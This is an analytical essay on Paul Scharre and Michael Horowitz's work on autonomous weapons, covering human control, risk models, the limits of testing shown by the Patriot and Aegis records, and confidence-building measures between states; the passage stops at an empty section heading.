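# Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on the testing and reliability of autonomous weapons

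## What an autonomous weapon is and how its risk is measured, 2012 to 2016

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets that no human has individually chosen. Militaries have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and civilian progress in robotics and computing has made wider uses possible. Much of the public debate is about whether such weapons could comply with the law of war and whether anyone should build them. A narrower question is reliability, meaning whether a military can know before it sends out a weapon that it will attack what its operators intended. Militaries try to answer this through test and evaluation (T&E), the trials and analysis they use, both before and after fielding a system, to judge whether it works as intended.

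Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz have written on that question, together and separately, since the early 2010s. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to his CNAS staff biography, *Paul Scharre*. He then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, where he is now executive vice president. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was an adjunct fellow at CNAS and Scharre's co-author in the Ethical Autonomy Project, which the two set up in 2014 with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024 and has since returned to the university, according to Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the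 arguments are Scharre's and Horowitz's own.

### The 2012 directive and three kinds of human control

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on November 21, 2012. It was the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Its stated aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on people or objects that the human operators did not intend to hit. The directive defines failure broadly to include coding errors, broken parts, operator mistakes, jamming, enemy decoys and situations nobody anticipated, so a weapon can fail even when every component works as designed.

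The directive relies heavily on testing. Developers must verify hardware and software, run realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and look for behavior that emerges only in complex surroundings. After any later change, they must run regression tests to check that existing safety features still work. For most weapons outside a few permitted classes, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development and again before fielding, and the standard of testing must match the harm a failure could do. The directive sets no numerical pass mark. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive every part of that senior review, including testing, except the legal check. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that the 2023 rewrite kept, as Scharre noted for CNAS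 (2023).

The form that judgment takes depends on the human's role, and Scharre and Horowitz (2015) sorted weapons by that role in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", meaning that it engages only targets a human has chosen or approved. An ordinary homing missile is semi-autonomous because a pilot fires it at a particular aircraft, even though it then steers itself and often can't be called back.

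A supervised autonomous weapon engages targets on its own while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The American Aegis and Patriot air defenses have such modes. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defenses. Countries want them because a barrage of missiles can arrive faster than anyone can approve each shot. With a fully autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot watch or step in. Their main example was the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over a wide area until it detects a radar that fits its criteria, then dives into it.

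The classification depends on whether a person knew the specific target at launch and has little to do with how advanced the machine is. A Harpy's sensor may be no more advanced than a homing missile's, but the person launching a Harpy does not know its specific target. This is also why Human Rights Watch could write in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Scharre and Horowitz treated the Harpy as a rare exception already in service.

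### Scharre's model of risk

The directive named probability and consequences but did not analyze either. Scharre (2016) analyzed both in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He set aside law and ethics and considered only the risk from a weapon that does its job lawfully under most conditions, an assumption fairly generous to the weapons.

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. A person who is not steering a machine keeps control of it by predicting where it will go wrong and not using it there, and by correcting it when it does go wrong. More complex software can handle more situations, but its limits are harder to predict, even for trained operators. Scharre connects this to the theory of normal accidents, which holds that complex, fast-moving systems eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw.

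A weapon's probability of failure is specific to the environment it operates in, and multiplying it by the number of occasions on which the weapon could fail gives the expected number of failures. Scharre gives the example of a weapon that showed a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces, in testing. Over a million encounters with friendly forces, that means about a hundred such attacks.

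He calls the consequences "damage potential", meaning the harm a failing system can do before a human can correct it. It depends on five factors.

- **Inherent hazard.** This covers the task, the armament, the kind of target and the surroundings. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks.
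- **Time from failure to correction.** A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits after each engagement. A supervised one keeps going until its operator notices the fault, understands it and acts. A fully autonomous one keeps going until its mission ends.
- **Speed of engagement.** A steering wheel in a self-driving car is of little use at highway speed to a passenger who is not paying attention, and a stop button on a fast weapon can be equally hollow.
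- **Ammunition carried.**
- **Geographic reach.**

Scharre offers no formula, but made-up figures show how the parts work together. Suppose a supervised gun fires on a new target every five seconds, and its operator needs a minute to see that something is wrong and shut it off. The gun could make up to twelve wrong engagements in that minute, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition or targets in range. If the operator needed only half a minute, the maximum would fall to six. With no operator, the only limits would be the gun's ammunition, its range and the number of available targets.

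### The same error in four weapons

Scharre then applies the model to four weapons for destroying enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four carry the same seeker and the same faulty targeting software, which misidentifies friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

The HARM, a high-speed American missile that homes in on radars, has a range of up to 90 kilometers and travels at more than 1,200 kilometers per hour. It therefore flies for about four and a half minutes, which is too short to search for a target, so a crew has to fire it at a radar whose position they know or strongly suspect. A targeting fault does harm only if the wrong object is in the seeker's field of view during the brief period when the seeker is on. If that happens, the crew can choose not to fire another missile.

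The Harpy can cover 500 kilometers at 185 kilometers per hour, which keeps it in the air for over two and a half hours. Its operators need only a general idea of where radars might be. A Harpy with the same fault therefore has hours of flight over a large area in which it could come across a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it after launch. Unlike a crew launching a HARM, they also cannot check whether each radar is in a city. Scharre counts all this as greater damage potential. By his own definition, some of it is greater probability instead, since a single Harpy, like a single HARM, can destroy at most one wrong target. The consequences differ between the two weapons when many are in the air at once.

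His semi-autonomous drone would also loiter over a wide area, but when it found a radar, it would send the target data to a remote controller, perhaps with an image of the surroundings, and launch a HARM-like missile only if the controller approved. Here the fault produces a bad suggestion. A controller who wrongly accepts it fires one missile at the wrong target and can then halt the rest. This protection is limited by the controller's attention and information, as one of the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 showed.

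A fully autonomous drone has no human controller, so it could go on striking the wrong objects until its missiles ran out. Depending on its design, it might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles. It could be dangerous even when it recognizes targets correctly. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A drone that can return could patrol during a crisis, correctly identify an enemy radar, and attack it when no one on its own side wanted to start a war.

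Because the comparison holds the software constant, the difference in harm comes from human control, flight time and ammunition. The comparison does not show which weapon is riskier overall, because a real autonomous drone might have much better software than a real HARM. Scharre allows that the drone's failure rate could be lower than that of a weapon under human control.

### Why identical weapons fail together

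A military would buy such drones by the hundred, all running the same code. Any flaw or opening for hackers in one is probably in all of them, so Scharre asks planners to consider the total damage that all weapons of a type in operation at one time could do. People in the same situation, by contrast, come to different conclusions, and thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

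The following numbers are illustrative and are not Scharre's. Take a thousand operators, each of whom has a 1% chance of a wrong engagement on a given day, independently of the others. Take also a thousand identical weapons with a 1% chance, on that day, of one shared failure that affects them all. The expected number of errors is the same:

- operators: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- identical weapons: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

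The operators will nearly always make between a few and twenty errors a day, and the chance of thirty or more is below one in a million. The weapons will make none on 99 days out of 100 and a thousand on the remaining day, so on most days they look better than the people they replaced. Testing them on fifty separate days would miss the fault about three times in five.

Both cases are extremes. Soldiers share training, orders and bad intelligence, so their errors do cluster, and identical weapons in different places will not all meet the condition that triggers the fault. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, and an enemy who discovers the fault has a strong reason to trigger it everywhere at once.

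### The case for precision

The strongest reply to Scharre is that soldiers kill many people by mistake, and some on purpose, and that machines might do so less often. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that autonomous systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers. He does not expect them to be perfect, only to do better than human soldiers. In a 2015 guest article for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he wrote that if they can, there may be a moral imperative to use them, and a ban would be premature.

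Scharre and Horowitz accept a good part of this. Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, pointed readers to their article on how guided weapons had reduced civilian suffering over the previous generation. Their 2015 paper attributes this to precision, since a military that can hit one building, or one floor of it, doesn't need to carpet-bomb the city. Horowitz was still making the point in 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. But a person picked the targets for those weapons, so their record, while good evidence for automating the aim, is much weaker evidence for letting software choose the targets.

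Scharre's answer to the rest is that weapons with a lower failure rate can still have a worse worst case. If the weapons in the example above were improved until the chance of a shared failure was 0.1%, the expected number of errors would drop to one, a tenth of the operators' figure, but there would still be one chance in a thousand of a thousand errors at once. Whether the weapons would then be preferable to the operators depends on how harm adds up. If a thousand wrong strikes are a thousand times as bad as one, the weapons' lower average makes them better, and Arkin is right. But the average is the wrong measure if a thousand wrong strikes could destroy an army's own front line or turn a crisis into a war.

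He also denies that precision requires removing the human operator. An operator today may guide the weapon, judge whether the attack is right, and stop it if something goes wrong. Over Serbia in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E did all three within seconds when they saw on their screen that the supposed radar looked like a church and steered the missile into a field. Software could take over the guiding, probably with better results, and leave the other two jobs to the operator. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, already works roughly like this. It tracks the incoming round, aims, and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, while a person confirms each target before it fires.

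CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) combined the two positions. It left open the possibility that the sensors used in self-driving cars might one day spare civilians in war, and it called for limits on autonomy so that failures do not become catastrophes. The compromise requires time and a working radio link. A missile barrage may leave no time, and Scharre thinks supervised autonomous defenses have clearly proven their value in that situation. He found the military value of offensive weapons operating beyond the reach of communications less clear, and thought the need would have to be "quite high" to justify the risk.

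## Why Scharre holds that testing cannot rule out accidents, 2016 to 2018

Scharre thinks no test program can show that a complex weapon is free of dangerous faults. He gave his reasons in a 2016 report and explained them at greater length in *Army of None* (Scharre, 2019; first published in 2018), which includes interviews with engineers, commanders and safety researchers. He wants more testing and expects it to make accidents rarer. But he argues that some chance of failure will remain, and that even a small chance matters in a weapon that could do great damage.

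Scharre starts from brittleness, a system's tendency to work well in the conditions its designers planned for and fail badly outside them. In 2011, IBM's Watson computer was beating two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* when it gave an answer that the host had just rejected from one of them. Watson could not take in other players' answers because its programmers had not expected this situation. A brittle system can still be safe if its users know its limits and use it only within them, and one purpose of testing is to find those limits. Scharre then explains why testers will miss some of them.

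### Errors, states and interactions

Long programs contain many errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At those rates, 20 million lines would contain:

- at the industry average: 300,000 to 1,000,000 errors
- after rigorous testing: 2,000 to 10,000 errors

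Most of these errors would be harmless or would never affect a decision to fire, and the rates come from a 2004 programming handbook, so they indicate only the scale of the problem. NASA eliminated the errors in its space shuttle software, but that program had about 500,000 lines, one-fortieth of the 20 million considered here, and Scharre considers NASA's labor-intensive method unworkable for much longer programs.

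Code with no errors can still fail in a situation that nobody tried. Scharre quotes a 2015 warning from the US Air Force's chief scientist that autonomy software has too many possible states for anyone to test each one. If a weapon's behavior depended on only 50 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether another radar is nearby, there would be 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A simulator running a million tests a second would need about 36 years to try them all. With ten more conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years.

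Testers therefore take samples and treat similar cases as one. This works for conditions that somebody has thought of. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the International Date Line, and their onboard computers crashed. The pilots lost navigation and followed their tanker aircraft back to land. Testing had not revealed this failure, even though the date line's location was well known.

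Scharre next draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which several small faults combine. Perrow called these accidents normal because they are to be expected over time, even if they are rare. They require a system complex enough for its parts to interact in unplanned ways, and tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part spreads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene.

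Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off the cooling pumps. A closed valve then blocked the emergency water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. By Perrow's standard, a weapon that fires without waiting for approval is more tightly coupled than one that waits, because it does not pause between one wrong engagement and the next.

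The people running a nuclear plant want it to work, but a weapon in war faces an enemy who will try to hack it, feed it false signals or exploit its predictable behavior. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials could occur in every engagement if the enemy learns to create the conditions that cause it. A military also cannot fully test its weapons against the enemy's autonomous systems, because neither side shares its software.

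One of Scharre's examples of an exploitable flaw came from a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. They took neural networks that recognized objects in photographs about as well as people did, and evolved images that the networks labeled as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. To people, the images looked like static or wavy lines. Clune told Scharre that retraining a network on such images did not help, because researchers could always evolve more. Scharre concluded in the book that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to use the deep neural networks of that time for autonomous targeting.

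The 2015 result concerns older image-recognition models and cannot settle how reliable current models are. Most of Scharre's argument doesn't depend on it. The F-22's software followed rules that programmers had written, and the points about untested states, tight coupling and enemies apply to any complex program. His further claim that neural networks fail in ways people cannot picture does depend on the 2015 result. Such failures would make it harder for an operator to predict where a weapon will go wrong.

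### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main military evidence is the Patriot air defense system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

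The first was a British Tornado descending toward an air base in Kuwait on March 23, according to the book's timeline (Scharre's report gives March 24). Its identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which signals that an aircraft is friendly, was not transmitting, for reasons that remain unknown. The Patriot battery could not have read the signal anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

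The crew's older equipment could not connect to the network. The lieutenant in charge, who was 22 and fresh out of training, asked other units by radio whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may not have been in a position to detect it. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so the shot needed the crew's approval, which they gave. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army psychologist's study of both shootdowns.

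The next day an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft. The Army then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby and to require human approval for any shot at an anti-radiation missile. Batteries could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which leave less time to react.

On April 2, a battery on the road to Baghdad detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from interference with another Patriot radar, because the units were lined up along the highway instead of spread out as usual. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, this amounted to an order to fire, and two missiles launched at once. With no ballistic missile to find, their seekers locked onto an American F/A-18 Hornet, whose IFF was working, and killed the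 pilot. In Hawley's account, the computer instead misclassified the Hornet itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

The Hornet shootdown supports Scharre's thesis better than the Tornado shootdown does, because it began with an interaction that no one had expected. In the Tornado case, Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but the developers did not fully fix the fault and the Army did not teach crews about it. That case is therefore evidence that testing works and that organizations ignore the results. Hawley also faulted the tests themselves, because testers treated the crew's performance as secondary and assumed, without checking, that operators would make up for the known classification errors.

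### What a tested failure rate can show

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, and two of those (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The book also counts the F-16 incident and gets three of 12. The Defense Science Board instead compared the accidents with the number of times Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft, which it estimated in the millions, based on about 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition flights. A U.S. Army statement from December 2004 lists only 54 batteries, but the difference barely affects this comparison.

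Both ways of counting are correct. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even that low rate meant that nearly a fifth of the Patriots' engagements were mistakes.

The same thing could happen on a larger scale with Scharre's weapon that had a tested fratricide rate of 1 in 10,000. An official who hears "99.99% safe" may not expect a hundred attacks on friendly forces in a million encounters. Scharre does not ask how many tests would establish such a rate in the first place, but standard statistics give an answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough clean trials that a weapon with exactly that rate would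 pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is also poor compared with Patriot's. If there were two million encounters in 2003, its two shootdowns amount to a rate of one in a million, and confirming that rate would take about three million trials without a failure.

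No military can run that many live firings. A simulator can, but the result is only as good as the simulation. The trials must also be independent of one another and resemble wartime conditions. Thirty thousand runs of one scenario reveal little more than the first. Before the Hornet shootdown, the Patriot could have scored perfectly in a simulator that never lined up its radars along a highway.

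When people can't measure a failure rate, their position in an organization affects their estimate of it. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle program ended with two losses in 135 flights.

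### Submarines, Aegis ships and the critics of normal accident theory

Some organizations, known as high-reliability organizations, run dangerous and complex systems for decades with very few accidents. Their record is the main evidence against Perrow's normal accident theory. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a program of repeated inspection for every part that a submarine needs to stay safe. By the time of the book, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the program. At the old rate it would have lost about 18. Submarines improved in other ways over those years, so SUBSAFE does not explain the whole improvement, but Perrow's theory would not have predicted such a record.

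Aegis, the system that controls the radars and missiles of more than 80 American warships, is closer to an autonomous weapon because one of its modes fires without further approval. Scharre contrasts it with Patriot, whose crews in 2003 chose among a handful of modes with rules that engineers had written years earlier. An Aegis crew writes its own rules for each deployment. On arrival, the crew disables the weapons with a hardware key and tests the rules to see whether anything in the area would trigger a shot. Only the captain can activate the rules, or delegate that power in writing. In a simulated engagement that Scharre watched, an officer turned the key to allow one automatic shot and turned it back as soon as the missile had left.

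The Navy learned some of this caution from a disaster in 1988, when the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Scharre reported in 2018 that nothing similar had happened in nearly thirty years. But in December 2024, US Central Command announced that the USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, had mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

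Scharre had already doubted that the Navy's peacetime record would carry over to autonomous weapons in war. High-reliability organizations learn from daily practice, but militaries are at peace most of the time and so get little daily practice at war. These organizations also do not normally face anyone who is trying to make them fail. Above all, they depend on people who notice when something is odd and adapt, and no such people are present when a fully autonomous weapon acts.

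Scharre also thinks few militaries could copy the Navy's methods. The submarine and Aegis crews are small communities with strict habits and leaders who put safety first. Hawley told him that the US Army was "too sloppy an organization" to insist on the same rigor. Patriot commanders are judged by how many trained crews they keep ready, which discourages demanding training. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Scharre thinks it would be "effectively impossible" to hold every autonomous weapon in many countries to SUBSAFE standards.

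Other critics object that no safety record could refute the theory, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that management failures explain even Three Mile Island. The Tornado shootdown fits that view well, since testers knew of the fault and the crew did not. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from CNA, a research organization unconnected with CNAS, rated the real risk of fratricide and civilian casualties from commonly feared problems as low. This was partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process for controlling force.

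The political scientist Scott Sagan expected the safety record of American nuclear weapons to support the high-reliability school, but he found so many close calls that he sided with Perrow. Still, none of these led to an accidental detonation, so the record is consistent with both views.

These objections weaken the claim that accidents are "inevitable" more than they weaken Scharre's advice. Good management could have prevented the Tornado shootdown and perhaps most accidents like it, but confirming a very low failure rate would still take just as many trials, whether or not Perrow's theory is right.

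### A human as the fail-safe

Because testing will miss some failures, Scharre wants a person to act as a circuit breaker who can stop a weapon after its first wrong shot. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

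Scharre credits human involvement with keeping single Patriot shootdowns from turning into mass fratricide, but the Tornado shootdown complicates that claim. The crew saw what they thought was a missile disappear from the screen and ended their shift believing they had succeeded. The Army discovered the mistake only after the aircraft failed to return, and then changed the rules for its batteries. The correction took hours or days, and it came in time partly because there were few targets. In a heavy raid, the same crew could have repeated the error several times before anyone knew.

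The crews also showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Hawley reports that the Patriot community's culture emphasized "trusting the system without question". Crews had a reason to do so, because a mass missile attack leaves no time for doubt. An Army briefing from July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), added that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air. An operator who rejects nine out of ten bad recommendations cuts the number of wrong shots to a tenth, but this protection disappears if the operator accepts every recommendation.

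People can also make the original mistake. The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down was on a commercial route with its IFF transmitting. The sailors had the information they needed but missed it while fighting Iranian boats. Scharre thinks more automation might have saved the airliner.

Scharre proposed combining humans and computers, and in 2016 he cited chess as evidence, writing that the best players in the world were teams of the two. This is no longer true, because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play. Scharre had conceded in a note that people already added nothing in very fast games and would probably add nothing in slower ones as computers improved.

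Losing the analogy weakens his general claim that teams outperform machines, especially where time is short, but it does less damage to the case for a fail-safe. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so a program never meets a situation outside the game. A chess player never has to do what Petrov did when he recognized that the warning made no sense.

Whether a person can do the same with a weapon depends largely on its design and on training. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blames brittleness on design, not operators, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, and Hawley's team called for replacing drills with training that exercised judgment. Around 2006 the Army tested new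 Patriot software meant to correct the faults seen in the war. Hawley wrote that fratricides like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent" in the test.

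## Rushed testing and confidence-building measures between states, from 2018

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre argue that fear of a rival can lead a military to test its weapons less, even if it knows how to test them well. The paper also lists steps states could take to lower the risk. Parts of the argument are older. A 2018 CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, dealt with the loss of control that can follow when many militaries pursue technological superiority. In 2020, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked what role confidence-building measures could play in military AI.

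### How fear of a rival shortens testing

Militaries have strong reasons to test, because a weapon that fails in battle is little use to them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. But a military that expects its rival to field a new system soon also fears that every extra month of trials will leave it at a disadvantage, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Each may then cut test and evaluation short only because it expects the other to. Horowitz and Scharre think this pressure is highest just before and during wars.

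Whether reassurance can help depends on what a military would do if it were sure its rival was testing fully. The made-up scores below show how good each outcome is for one of two militaries.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests fully** | 3 | 0 |
| **It cuts testing short** | 2 | 1 |

With these scores, a military does best by doing whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival is testing fully with probability q, full testing is worth 3q and short testing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so it will test fully whenever q is above one half. Neither side wants an unsafe weapon, but both can end up with one if each suspects the other of cutting its testing short. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's gunslingers, each of whom may draw for fear that the other is about to.

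If fielding a weapon first gave a state a decisive lead, the 2 in the table might become a 4. Each state would then do better by cutting tests short, whatever its rival did, and reassurance would not change that. Scharre and Horowitz's proposals therefore assume that a hastily fielded weapon gives little advantage.

They call this a "race to the bottom" on safety and distinguish it from an arms race, in which each side builds more because the other does. They thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown because AI is a general-purpose technology, like the computer, and in 2021 they judged that military spending on it was still modest and looked like routine modernization. A race to the bottom can happen without a surge in spending, since two militaries with small AI budgets could still each skip the last six months of trials.

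There is little historical evidence for such a race. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. They also cite Germany's spending during the Second World War on jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Investing in immature technology, however, is a different mistake from skipping tests. Their clearest examples of competition adding to accident risk are commercial ones, self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots. Tests had revealed the Patriot fault behind the Tornado shootdown, but it went uncorrected, which shows that an army can neglect safety without pressure from a rival.

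Horowitz has since narrowed the conditions under which he expects a race. If AI improves quickly, accidents become less likely, and if it improves slowly, militaries will hold back because they can see that it isn't ready. He sees the greatest danger in between, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to field a system that still has serious reliability problems. He also says that autocratic rulers who distrust their own soldiers may want to replace them with machines, a motive that a rival's promise to test carefully would not remove.

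### Tested weapons that escalate a crisis

Good testing would still leave some dangers between states. A commander can tell a ship's captain to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and the captain will work out what that means when a foreign patrol boat comes too close. An autonomous vessel will do what it was programmed to do, even if the situation has made the instruction foolish. Horowitz and Scharre stress that this is not a malfunction. The vessel could pass every test, because testers check a system against its specification, and here the specification is at fault. Scharre's 2016 example of this is a patrol drone that correctly identifies an enemy radar and attacks it during a crisis.

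Two further problems make such an incident harder to contain. A government may be unable to recall a machine that is out of radio contact, so the machine could attack after leaders have agreed to stop fighting. Slow communication caused the same problem with human forces in the War of 1812, when the armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty. The other side also has to guess whether anyone intended the attack, as it does with human troops, but a machine adds the possibility that no person intended it.

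### Four measures to encourage testing

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as notification, transparency or agreed conduct, that states take to lower the risk of a war none of them wants. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the idea after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, beginning with a hotline between their leaders in 1963. CBMs are usually looser than arms control treaties and do not require a state to give up a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre examined four CBMs that concern testing.

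One measure Horowitz and Scharre discuss is for defense leaders to state publicly, alone or jointly, that military AI needs strong testing and evaluation. This could encourage other governments to do the same and give officials who argue for more testing something to cite when colleagues want to move faster. Critics might worry that too much emphasis on testing discourages experiments. Horowitz and Scharre reply that developers find faults through experiments, though they warn that safety must not become an excuse for inaction. The larger weakness is that a government can praise testing publicly without doing it. They think statements carry more weight alongside major spending on test institutions, which is harder to fake.

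One proposed confidence-building measure is for a state to publish how it tests autonomous weapons, without results or technical details of any weapon. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct them while keeping its own private. Countries that want to learn from the American military might join in. The risk is that rivals would also learn from what is published and field weapons that work better.

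**International standards.** States would agree on what counts as effective T&E for military AI, perhaps building on civilian standards. Horowitz and Scharre concede that nobody could enforce or verify these standards, and they expect modest gains, mainly among like-minded countries. A standard could still define "rigorous" testing, for example by specifying how many independent trials are needed to support a claimed failure rate. As with openness, the main risk is that a rival's weapons would become more reliable.

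One confidence-building measure would be for scientists from rival countries to do civilian research together on AI safety problems, such as making systems reliable, much as American and Soviet crews cooperated on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission in 1975. This would build a habit of cooperation as well as produce findings. But a method that makes a civilian system safer may also improve a weapon, so governments would have to choose the topics carefully.

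The paper presents all these measures as preliminary ideas to examine and explicitly does not advocate any of them. But two months later Horowitz called them "recommendations" and was pleased that a commission appointed by Congress had adopted some, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). He and Scharre had both consulted for that commission, so its support was not entirely independent.

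### Rules of conduct for autonomous systems

Because a well-tested machine can still escalate a crisis, the paper also considers rules for machines' encounters with foreign forces. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous maneuvers by their navies and set up regular consultations. A version for autonomous systems could add notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. One possible rule is that a machine may fire only after someone has fired at it, so that none would fire first if every country's machines followed the rule.

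A state could announce such a rule on its own, as a driver might announce which side of the road they will drive on. This works only while obeying the rule carries little disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before seizing or sinking a merchant ship. A submarine had to surface to comply, which exposed it to attack, and states abandoned the rules for unrestricted submarine warfare.

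The record of similar agreements is mixed. The 2021 paper refers to the 1972 agreement's "perceived success", while Horowitz wrote in 2026 that it had reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly border clashes in 2020, but the two sides mostly avoided using firearms, which probably limited the deaths.

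States could also mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. Marking is voluntary, so a state could lie, and many systems switch between modes with different degrees of autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misread could be worse than no signal.

Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarized zones or the flight paths of airliners. The most dangerous places are usually those that two countries claim, and a government may fear that staying out would weaken its claim. The paper therefore argues that such bans are likely to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have procedures for avoiding clashes.

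All such rules face the problem that nobody can see a machine's software from the outside. Two drones that look identical may carry different instructions, so a treaty limiting autonomy itself is very hard to verify. Horowitz and Scharre answer that rules of conduct avoid much of the problem, because other countries can watch what a drone does even if they can't read its code.

Observation works well for checking conduct that other countries have many chances to see. If a rival's drones keep their distance in 300 independent encounters out of 300, an observer can be 95% confident that they break the rule less than 1% of the time in those conditions. But an update could change the drones' behavior overnight, and observers learn little about a wartime mode from peacetime patrols. Observation also cannot confirm that a rival tested its drones properly, because a drone that behaves well may have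 gone through years of trials or may not yet have met the situation in which it fails. The four testing measures therefore depend much more on trust than the rules of conduct do.

### Helping a rival test its weapons

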